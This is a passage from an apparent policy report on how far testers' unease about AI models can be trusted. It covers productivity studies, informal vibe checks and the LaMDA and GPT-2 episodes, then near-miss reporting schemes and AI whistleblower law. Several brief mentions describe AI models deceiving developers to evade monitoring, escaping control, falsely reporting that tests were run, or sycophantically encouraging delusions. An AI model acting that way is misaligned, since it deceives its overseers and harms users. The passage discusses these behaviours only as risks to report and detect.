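The best measurement of the gap between impression and fact comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmers could use AI on each task.

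The developers predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that the saving had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers' estimate afterwards implied 48.

The measured times came mostly from the developers' own records of how long each task took. Those records were accurate enough to reveal the slowdown, but the developers still came away thinking they had worked faster. Each task was done only once, so nobody saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. Kahneman and Klein would not expect good intuition to develop without that feedback.

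Experts who had not done the work were even less accurate than the developers. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. Direct experience may have made the developers' estimates somewhat less wrong, though they had predicted smaller savings than the experts even before they started.

The trial involved few people, who worked on large, mature projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warn against concluding that AI is unhelpful elsewhere or that later models would not help.

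Later models probably do save developers time. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

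A developer who says that AI saves time is therefore more likely to be right now than in early 2025. The change comes from improvements in the tools, so it is weak evidence about whether developers have become better at judging them.

Their predictions may still help to identify where AI is most useful. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second experiment, estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. These estimates have the same selection problem as the original data. If the pattern is real, people can exaggerate how much a tool helps and still have some idea which tasks it helps with. The second ability would be more useful for a release decision, because a tester who overstates every problem by the same amount can still tell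 a manager which of two models is worse.

### What people mean when they say they are faster

A survey by METR (2026) suggests that some of the exaggeration comes from asking about speed rather than value. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but when METR asked about the value of what they produced, the median was only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording. Someone who used AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week might correctly report an enormous gain in speed, but the gain in value is much smaller if the dashboard wasn't worth a week's work.

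Some respondents had probably overestimated the value too. Seven reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected or overcorrected their estimates because of the earlier trial, or AI may have helped less with their work. METR also cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey (METR, 2026).

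In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not avoid the tasks they disliked doing with a weaker model, so the design removes one of the main problems with the second experiment. METR could test participants' impressions directly by also asking them, before showing them the results, how much the model had helped.

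The productivity trial is weak evidence against a tester who says that a model seems strange. To judge their own speed, developers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which they never see. A tester who notices odd behaviour is comparing the new model with earlier ones that they have used.

The trial is stronger evidence against relying on claims about how much something has changed. A tester who says that the new model makes false claims twice as often is comparing two rates, which few people count. The trial also gives reason for caution about favourable impressions. Its 16 experienced developers used a tool for weeks and believed it was saving them time when it wasn't, so a team's satisfaction with a model is poor evidence that the model does its work well.

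### Anthropic's staff and the pace of AI research

Staff impressions can also be compared, at least roughly, with a company's internal data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

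Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, which was rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

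In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure measures the speed of a person's work, while the factor of 2 measures the speed at which the company's models improve, so the gap between them doesn't show that staff exaggerated sixfold. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it.

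Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the numbers may even agree. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve at perhaps two to three times the old rate for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula that gives them equal importance:

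rate of improvement in methods ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment computing power^0.5

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate requires nine times the labour, because the square root of 9 is 3, and doubling it requires four times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at about 10, close to the staff's 12.

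But the answer depends heavily on what happened to computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. Because the exponents sum to 1, tripling both triples the rate of improvement. The same progress would then require only three times the labour, before allowing for harder ideas, and 12 would be far too high. The assessment therefore can't show whether the staff were right about their own speed. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, the developers estimated the same quantity that the researchers measured.

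The interviews suggest employees could tell that work had sped up but were much less sure why. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports that staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, while Tadepalli thinks the share was less than half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist asks whether the acceleration was mostly the delayed effect of a training method that had produced a similar jump at OpenAI a year earlier. The same is likely to be true of unease, since people who work with a model every day may notice a real change and still be wrong about its cause.

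Anthropic's official estimate of the pace was close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the private version of its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration just below a factor of two and added that it could plausibly be higher. The public version said only that it had not yet reached two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

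### Whether insiders or outsiders have been closer

Some outsiders had been sceptical of Anthropic staff's reports. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim about Anthropic's Mythos model. It interpreted a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that AI was as useful to the company as making every technical employee work four times as fast. Its author thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

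*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz found it odd that METR's report surprised so many people, since employees with access to the evidence had been saying much the same for months. If METR's central estimate is right, the employees were right that AI R&D was accelerating, even if they exaggerated how much.

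People who know the technology well also did slightly better in older forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for superforecasters (people with excellent general forecasting records) and experts in particular fields, including AI. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The AI experts didn't necessarily work at the leading companies, so this is only indirect evidence about insiders.

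All this is a modest reason to listen when insiders say that a model is more capable than outsiders think. But progress has been fast in recent years, so people who always expect rapid progress would have done well without any special insight, and they would do badly if progress slowed. A hundred forecasts about one trend are much less informative than a hundred about unrelated events. People who work at AI companies also have money at stake.

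Forecasting how capable models will become is also different from recognising a faulty model. If anything, insiders' record on capability makes their concern about a model's power more credible than their concern about its honesty, because nobody has measured how accurately they judge honesty.

### How people test models by feel

Many users test models informally, as OpenAI does with its vibe checks. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all AI experts or other technical workers, and 82% said they had tested models this way. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well an answer fitted into their work.

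In the survey, 86% of the volunteers said that they had at some point used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The experience is common, but the survey did not compare these impressions with any later evidence about the models, so it does not show how often they were right. People who try dozens of models will eventually find one that seems better or worse than its scores, even if the scores are sound.

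The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and videos to describe how people test by feel. They concluded that each person chooses what to ask and how to judge the answer. People judged correctness, style, trustworthiness and how humanlike the model seemed.

The researchers then tried to automate the process for coding tasks. Their system takes a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python, and rewrites problems from two coding benchmarks to suit that person. A language model then compares two other models' answers from that person's point of view. They used four invented users and four pairs of models.

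The beginner's preference between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o reversed when the system rewrote the problems for a beginner. One model won about 91% of the comparisons with the original problems, and the other won 94% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting the problems without tailoring them made almost no difference, so the tailoring caused the reversal. The effect was much smaller for the invented advanced user, who preferred the same model either way.

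This experiment suggests that two testers can disagree about a model because they used it differently, and that both can be right about what they saw, although no human judged the answers and there was no hidden fault to find. If only one tester in ten is uneasy, but that tester is also the only one who used the model for long unsupervised tasks, a manager has little reason to treat that person as an outlier, because the other nine have provided almost no evidence about how the model behaves on such tasks.

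Practitioners who build products on other companies' models also rely heavily on impressions. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of these practitioners, in fields including health care, law and education, and identified ten evaluation practices, ranging from informal vibe checks to organisational work such as agreeing on what to test. The researchers regard informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models, and think companies should support them rather than treat them only as a stopgap until better metrics are available. They also cite earlier research at Microsoft, where teams spent about 77% of their evaluation effort on manual testing.

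The gap in the title is that teams often collect evidence of a problem but can't turn it into an improvement. A chatbot may give a bad answer because its model is weak, its instructions are poor, or it retrieved the wrong document. Similarly, a tester at an AI company who feels that a new model is careless may be reacting to a change in the system prompt or in the software that lets the model use tools. The company can check by running the old model with the new software. If the old model now feels careless too, the tester was responding to something real, but the unease was not evidence against the new model.

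Neither of the two studies tested whether these people's impressions were accurate. Both studies establish that testing by feel is common and that people do it in recognisable ways, so its accuracy could be measured.

### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He had begun talking to it the previous autumn to check whether it used discriminatory language, and became convinced he was talking to a person. He sent executives a document making the case. Google investigated and rejected the claim and put him on leave, then dismissed him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies.

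Most AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, but there is no agreed test for sentience, so we can't score his claim as a hit or a false alarm as confidently as we could score a missed infection. His evidence was LaMDA's moving statements about its feelings. LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and conversation, so it would probably have produced such statements whether or not it had feelings. Their likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1.

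Lemoine's response to contrary evidence had a similar weakness. When the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, its answer was no. Lemoine said LaMDA was telling her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. That may well have been true, but the same tendency would equally explain why LaMDA told Lemoine it was a person.

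His reaction was much better evidence for a different claim, that a chatbot could convince an experienced tester that it was a person. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team, wrote in the same newspaper that they had warned the company about this danger. A manager who dealt only with the question Lemoine raised would have missed the danger. When a model alarms someone, its effect on them can be informative even if their explanation is wrong.

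### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but released only a small version. The company was worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It said at the time that it wasn't sure this was the right decision. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

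The warning about GPT-2 was a stated concern about misuse rather than an unexplained feeling, but it shows how hard it can be to judge whether a warning was right. It looks like a false alarm if it meant that releasing GPT-2 would cause serious harm, since the full model has been public since 2019 without any known disaster. It was largely right if it meant that models of this kind would soon flood the internet with spam and convincing fakes, although later, better models were responsible.

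The delay also makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks with outside researchers, and other people had time to prepare. Some of the feared harm might have happened if the company had released everything in February. But the delay can't explain much of the result, since two graduate students published their own replica of the full model in August and no wave of abuse followed.

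The nurses at the Mayo Clinic were right about 3% of the time by one standard and 77% by another. Whether the warning about GPT-2 was right also depends on the standard used. To measure the accuracy of such warnings, someone has to write down what each warning is about, and by when it should come true, before anybody knows the outcome. Otherwise supporters and critics can each choose the version of the claim that suits them.

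### Why remembered cases mislead

Arguments about developers' unease mostly rely on the cases people remember, which are a poor sample. People tend to retell a warning that turned out to be right, especially if managers ignored it. If a tester feels that a model is off and it then works well for a year, the tester has little reason to mention the feeling later. When a model fails and nobody had felt uneasy beforehand, people talk about the failure and rarely mention that the testers felt fine.

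The example from the start of this report, an invented company with 100 updates, shows how much selective retelling can matter. Suppose people retell all three correct warnings but only two of the 19 false alarms, and forget that nobody was worried about the two faults the testers missed.

| | Full record | What people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 3 | 3 |
| False alarms | 19 | 2 |
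| Faults nobody felt | 2 | 0 |
| Share of warnings that were right | 14% | 60% |
| Share of faults that testers sensed | 60% | 100% |

Anyone who relied on the remembered cases would think that most warnings were right and that testers never missed a fault. They also could not calculate a false-alarm rate or a likelihood ratio, because those cases leave out the 76 sound updates that worried nobody.

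Selection can also make unease look less reliable than it is. Lemoine's alarm about LaMDA and the alarm about GPT-2 are famous partly because many people thought they were absurd, which makes them convenient examples for anyone who wants to dismiss the next alarm. People tend to remember the dramatic cases, both where the unease was right and where it was wrong. A manager who has heard about GPT-4o and one who has heard about LaMDA may reach opposite conclusions about the same tester, both based on little evidence.

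Memory also distorts honest people's accounts. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later asked the students to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a tester who had a vague bad feeling about an update may, after it fails, remember identifying the fault. This could partly explain why accounts of the GPT-4o warning differ, though dated Slack messages could settle what the staff knew before the launch.

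## How near-miss reporting and whistleblower rules treat unproven concerns

To learn how often its testers' unease was right, a company would need dated reports of it, including the many that came to nothing. Staff will file such reports only if the company accepts concerns they cannot prove. Reporting systems in aviation, medicine and nuclear regulation have accepted such concerns for decades. Whistleblower laws also have to specify how much a person must know to be protected. The minimum knowledge required varies widely between systems.

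### Aviation hazards

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how early they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

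The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting hazards. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA began paying NASA to run the scheme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can use it to report any actual or potential hazard. They don't have to show that anyone was nearly hurt or explain what caused the problem.

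Suppose a pilot landing at night mistakes a taxiway's lights for the runway's and almost lines up with the taxiway. She sends NASA an account of what happened, with her name and telephone number on a separate strip of the form. At least two analysts read it, looking first for anything urgent. Many of NASA's analysts for these reports are retired pilots and controllers, and they may telephone her to ask about the lights. Once they have no more questions, NASA returns the strip to her with a date stamp and keeps no copy. The analysts remove names, replace the airline's name with a general label, and reduce the date to a month and the time to a six-hour block. The account then goes into a public database.

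If NASA's analysts think the airport lights a pilot reported are dangerous, they alert the FAA, the airport or whoever else could fix them. They don't have to establish first that the pilot was right, and NASA cannot order anyone to act. The people who run the airport can go and look at the lights.

The returned strip proves when the pilot reported, which matters if she broke a rule. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the name attached.

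This immunity suits a pilot who may be at fault, but a tester who feels uneasy about a model usually hasn't broken any rule. The tester is more likely to fear annoying a manager who wants to launch, so a company copying the scheme would have to promise a different kind of protection. It could still copy the practice of sending reports to people who have no power over the reporter's career.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has had more than two million since 1976. Even that many reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs, because nobody knows what share of events people report. For example, if one airline's pilots file 50 reports about confusing runway lights and another's file 10, the first airline may have had five times as many incidents, or both may have had the same number and the first airline's pilots may be more willing to report them. A campaign to encourage reporting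 could also raise the count in a year when flying became safer. NASA therefore treats the number of reports about a type of event as the minimum number that occurred.

An AI company that collected only voluntary reports of unease couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio either, because it wouldn't hear from testers who felt fine. The reports would still help it find hazards to check.

### Suspected drug reactions

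A doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient often has less evidence than the pilot, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. The UK's Yellow Card scheme collects these suspicions. The government set it up in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now runs it. Health professionals and patients can both report a suspected reaction without being sure that the drug caused it.

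One such report is weak evidence about a drug, so the regulator pools the reports. Its statisticians look for a drug that accounts for an unusually large share of reports of a particular reaction. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis published a simple method for doing this, the proportional reporting ratio. They illustrated it with the antibiotic rifabutin and reports of uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye.

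| | Rifabutin | All other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of uveitis | 41 | 754 |
| Reports of other reactions | 14 | 591,958 |
| Total | 55 | 592,712 |

Uveitis made up 41 of the 55 reports about rifabutin (74.5%), compared with 754 of the 592,712 reports about other drugs (0.127%). Its share was about 586 times as high for rifabutin. Doctors didn't need to know about the other cases to file any of these 41 reports.

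A ratio that high is exceptional. Evans and colleagues counted a combination of drug and reaction as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a result on a standard statistical test that was unlikely to be due to chance. They tried these criteria on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating, and 17% needed further investigation. Meeting the criteria is a reason to investigate a suspicion, but isn't enough on its own to take a drug off the market.

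The calculation resembles a likelihood ratio, but it compares shares of reports, not rates of illness among patients. We can't tell from the 41 cards how many people took rifabutin or how many of them had eye trouble without reporting it. The ratio can also change while the drug's danger stays the same. If a newspaper story prompted 1,000 people to report rashes from rifabutin, uveitis would make up only 41 of 1,055 reports, and the ratio would fall from 586 to about 31. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies also found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

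AI companies have far fewer testers than Britain has doctors, but they could pool small remarks in a similar way. Suppose that testers write a short note after each session, and that 30 of 600 notes (5%) on earlier models describe the model as evasive, compared with 12 of 40 (30%) on a new one. The rate is six times higher, so someone should check the new model for evasiveness, even if none of the 12 testers thought their own remark worth raising. The ratio would be much weaker evidence if the testers had discussed the model with each other, because the 12 notes might all come from one person's impression.

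### Disagreement at the nuclear regulator

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with the agency's position on a technical, legal or policy question can file a "differing professional opinion". They have to describe the prevailing view, explain how their own view differs, and assess what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt theirs. A panel of colleagues who weren't involved in the original decision then examines the case, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager decides based on the panel's report, and the employee can appeal.

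Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence assumed, and that the plant should shut down until its operator showed it could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck had to make an argument that others could examine, but he didn't have to prove that an earthquake would damage the plant.

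Unlike a suggestion box, the process requires managers to give the employee a reasoned answer. But Peck could name the faults and the licence condition. Someone who only felt that the plant was unsafe would have nothing to write in the section of the form on how their view differs from the agency's. The process would suit a developer whose unease had already become an objection, but a company that offered nothing else would miss unease that had not yet reached that point.

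### California's two standards of belief

Reporting systems can accept weak evidence partly because a report obliges nobody to do much. Whistleblower law has heavier consequences because it limits what an employer may do to the person who reports. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and contains the main American rules written for AI companies. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarizes the bill and sets out its two standards.

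Under the Act, an AI developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have *reasonable cause to believe* either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

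A large developer must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. To use it, a covered employee need only believe in good faith that their information indicates such a danger or violation. Good faith requires only that the belief be sincere, while reasonable cause also requires that the available facts could lead a sensible person in the employee's position to the same belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

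The US Labor Department's review board applied a similar test under a financial whistleblower law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011). It held that the imagined reasonable person should have the same training and experience as the employee. A California court need not follow that decision, but its reasoning matters for concerns based on tacit knowledge. A veteran tester could argue that the same conversation with a model would have alarmed other veterans, even if a layman would have noticed nothing. That argument would be much easier to make if another veteran had read the conversation and agreed.

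#### Who the law covers

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by losing control of a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to injury or loss. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

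Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read the definition. It could cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. It might well exclude a tester who checks a model's tone and personality before launch, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025. Contractors are generally not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety.

The Act applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply to "large developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. AI companies have since trained much larger models, so more of them have presumably passed the computing threshold.

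Any employee, covered or not, is protected when reporting a violation of the law to the authorities or to someone in the company who can correct it. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If a company promised in its framework to record testers' concerns before every launch, failing to do so would be a violation. A tester could then report the missing record without having to show that the model was dangerous.

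#### What happens after a report

The company must give the person who used the anonymous channel a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive that briefing (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

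Monthly updates are a good idea for people who report any kind of unease. Those who hear nothing back tend to conclude that reporting is pointless, and they miss feedback that could improve their judgement. The quarterly briefing can help directors notice when managers keep dismissing the same worry, but it is too slow for release decisions. OpenAI, for example, launched and withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week.

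LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and the Act doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. LawAI also found a gap between the two standards, because an employee who sincerely fears a danger but lacks reasonable cause is allowed to use the anonymous channel but has no claim under the Act if the company identifies and punishes them for it.

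### Where a bare hunch falls

The table shows how each system's standard would apply to a hypothetical tester if the system covered AI models. She has spent two days working with a new model and feels that something is wrong with it. She can show her conversations with it but cannot point to a fault.

| System | What the reporter needs | Whether her unease would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting | A hazard or event they can describe | Probably, if she describes the sessions that worried her |
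| Yellow Card | A suspicion that a product caused a particular reaction | Not until she can name something the model did |
| Nuclear regulator | A stated disagreement and its likely consequences | No |
| SB 53, anonymous channel | A sincere belief that their information indicates catastrophic danger or a violation | Only if she really believes that |
| SB 53, protection from retaliation | Reasonable cause for the same belief | Probably not |

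SB 53 requires a belief about a specific danger. A tester who senses only that "something is off" may not believe that the model could kill people, so she might have nothing to report through the channel, however sincere or reasonable she is. If she does believe that the model is hiding dangerous aims, good faith may be enough for her to use the channel. To be protected from retaliation, she would also need facts, such as a transcript in which the model misled her about what it had done.

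A company can accept more than the law requires. It could ask a worried tester only which model she used, what she was doing, when the feeling began and how strong it is, without requiring her to give a cause. It could also promise not to punish anyone for an honest report. That would fill the gap LawAI identified without new legislation, although employees would have to trust the promise.

### Whether the legal standard should be lower

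Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that California's standard is too demanding. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Luskin expects companies to contest every phrase in court, and thinks employees with reasonable worries will keep quiet because they doubt they can meet the standard.

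LawAI shares much of this concern. AI risks are new and probabilistic, so an employee can rarely say how many people a fault would hurt. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, whereas New York's whistleblower law can cover a danger to one person. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up across many separate users. If a model such as the updated GPT-4o encouraged delusions in thousands of people in separate conversations, it might do great damage without causing an incident that counted.

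These strong objections mostly concern the size and kind of danger that qualifies, not how sure the employee must be. A legislature could lower the threshold to one death and still require reasonable cause. It could also accept good faith but keep the threshold at 50, which would do little to help a tester who had no idea how many people were at risk.

Luskin also wants a lower standard of belief, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, as protecting anyone who reports in good faith. That seems mistaken, because the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules under Dodd-Frank require a reasonable belief that the information relates to a possible violation, which is close to California's test. LawAI lists "reasonable cause" among SB 53's advantages and describes it as friendly to whistleblowers.

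There are also good reasons for the law to require more than sincerity. Sincerity is very hard to disprove, so an employee who expected to lose their job for other reasons could report a vague worry and then claim retaliation. Reports to the Attorney General also take up the time of officials who so far have little AI expertise. Like a police officer's hunch, a tester's unease can justify looking further, such as through another week of internal testing, but a state investigation or a lawsuit over a dismissal needs facts that others can examine.

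An employee has to decide whether to speak before knowing how a judge will view their reasons. Somebody with a fairly good case may stay silent because they could lose their career if they have misjudged it. The fines for retaliation offer little reassurance. LawAI notes that the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The employee's own lawsuit is probably a bigger deterrent, because a court can award damages. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company also has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

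The best compromise may be to protect good-faith reports made inside the company and keep the reasonable-cause requirement for reports made outside it. Internal reports take little effort to check and go to people who can examine the model. The risk of invented worries would remain, but an employer could still dismiss someone for a reason unrelated to the report.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object instead that the Act leaves too much to individual employees. Developers must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but they don't have to report the details of a particular risk, or update the assessment when they discover a new one, until harm has occurred. An employee who notices a new risk therefore has to decide whether to endanger their job by reporting it. Legislators also removed the bill's protection for outside evaluators at a late stage,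 so a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from going to a regulator. Koch founded a charity that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but the omission is real. Evaluators see models from several companies, which should help them recognise when one is unusual.

### Federal and European rules

In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the industry, and a concern would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage to be protected. According to Luskin, workers would need only to act in good faith when flagging a possible violation, though the bill as introduced seems to use the familiar standard of reasonable belief. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this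 Congress ends in early January 2027.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply with questions through the tool. From 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

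The directive comes closer than SB 53 to accepting a hunch. It covers "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have happened or may happen, provided the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Reporters who make an honest mistake keep their protection, but the directive's preamble excludes unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay. The tester with an unexplained feeling would still need something to support it, and her suspicion would have to concern a breach of law. She could probably use the tool from San Francisco, but European law would give her little protection if an American employer dismissed her.

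Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they think nobody in their own government understands the subject. In a survey by Koch's organisation, every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to every employee. The doubt still matters for unease in particular, because an official needs considerable knowledge to tell a veteran's odd feeling from an ordinary complaint. California's Attorney General was only beginning to hire an AI expert when Ganz and Koch wrote.

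### Asking an outside expert first

A worried employee may only want to know whether the worry makes sense. Colleagues may have a stake in the launch, and confidentiality agreements make it risky to ask a friend outside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the charity Koch founded, runs a free service called Third Opinion for people in this position.

The employee sends a question through an encrypted, anonymous form, leaving out confidential information and anything that would identify them or their company. The employee and the charity, AIWI, choose suitable independent experts together. The experts agree to keep the question confidential and send their answers through the same system. If there is time and everybody consents, the experts can see one another's answers and revise their own. The charity deletes the conversation within 21 days of the case closing. Asking a question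 doesn't commit the employee to any further action, and AIWI hopes the answer will often resolve the worry. If it doesn't, the charity can introduce the employee to lawyers who specialise in whistleblowing and help find money for the lawyers' fees.

The service accepts people who don't yet know whether they have a concern, a situation most whistleblower law doesn't address. It could also tell an employee how common a behavior is. Someone alarmed that a model's output sometimes falsely reports that a test was run might learn that models from every company do this, or that the experts have never seen it happen in the way described.

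Consulting an expert who never uses the model is less suitable for unease that the employee can't describe. The employee has to turn the feeling into a general question and remove revealing details, which may include the ones that caused the unease. A colleague with access to the same model could probably learn more in an afternoon.

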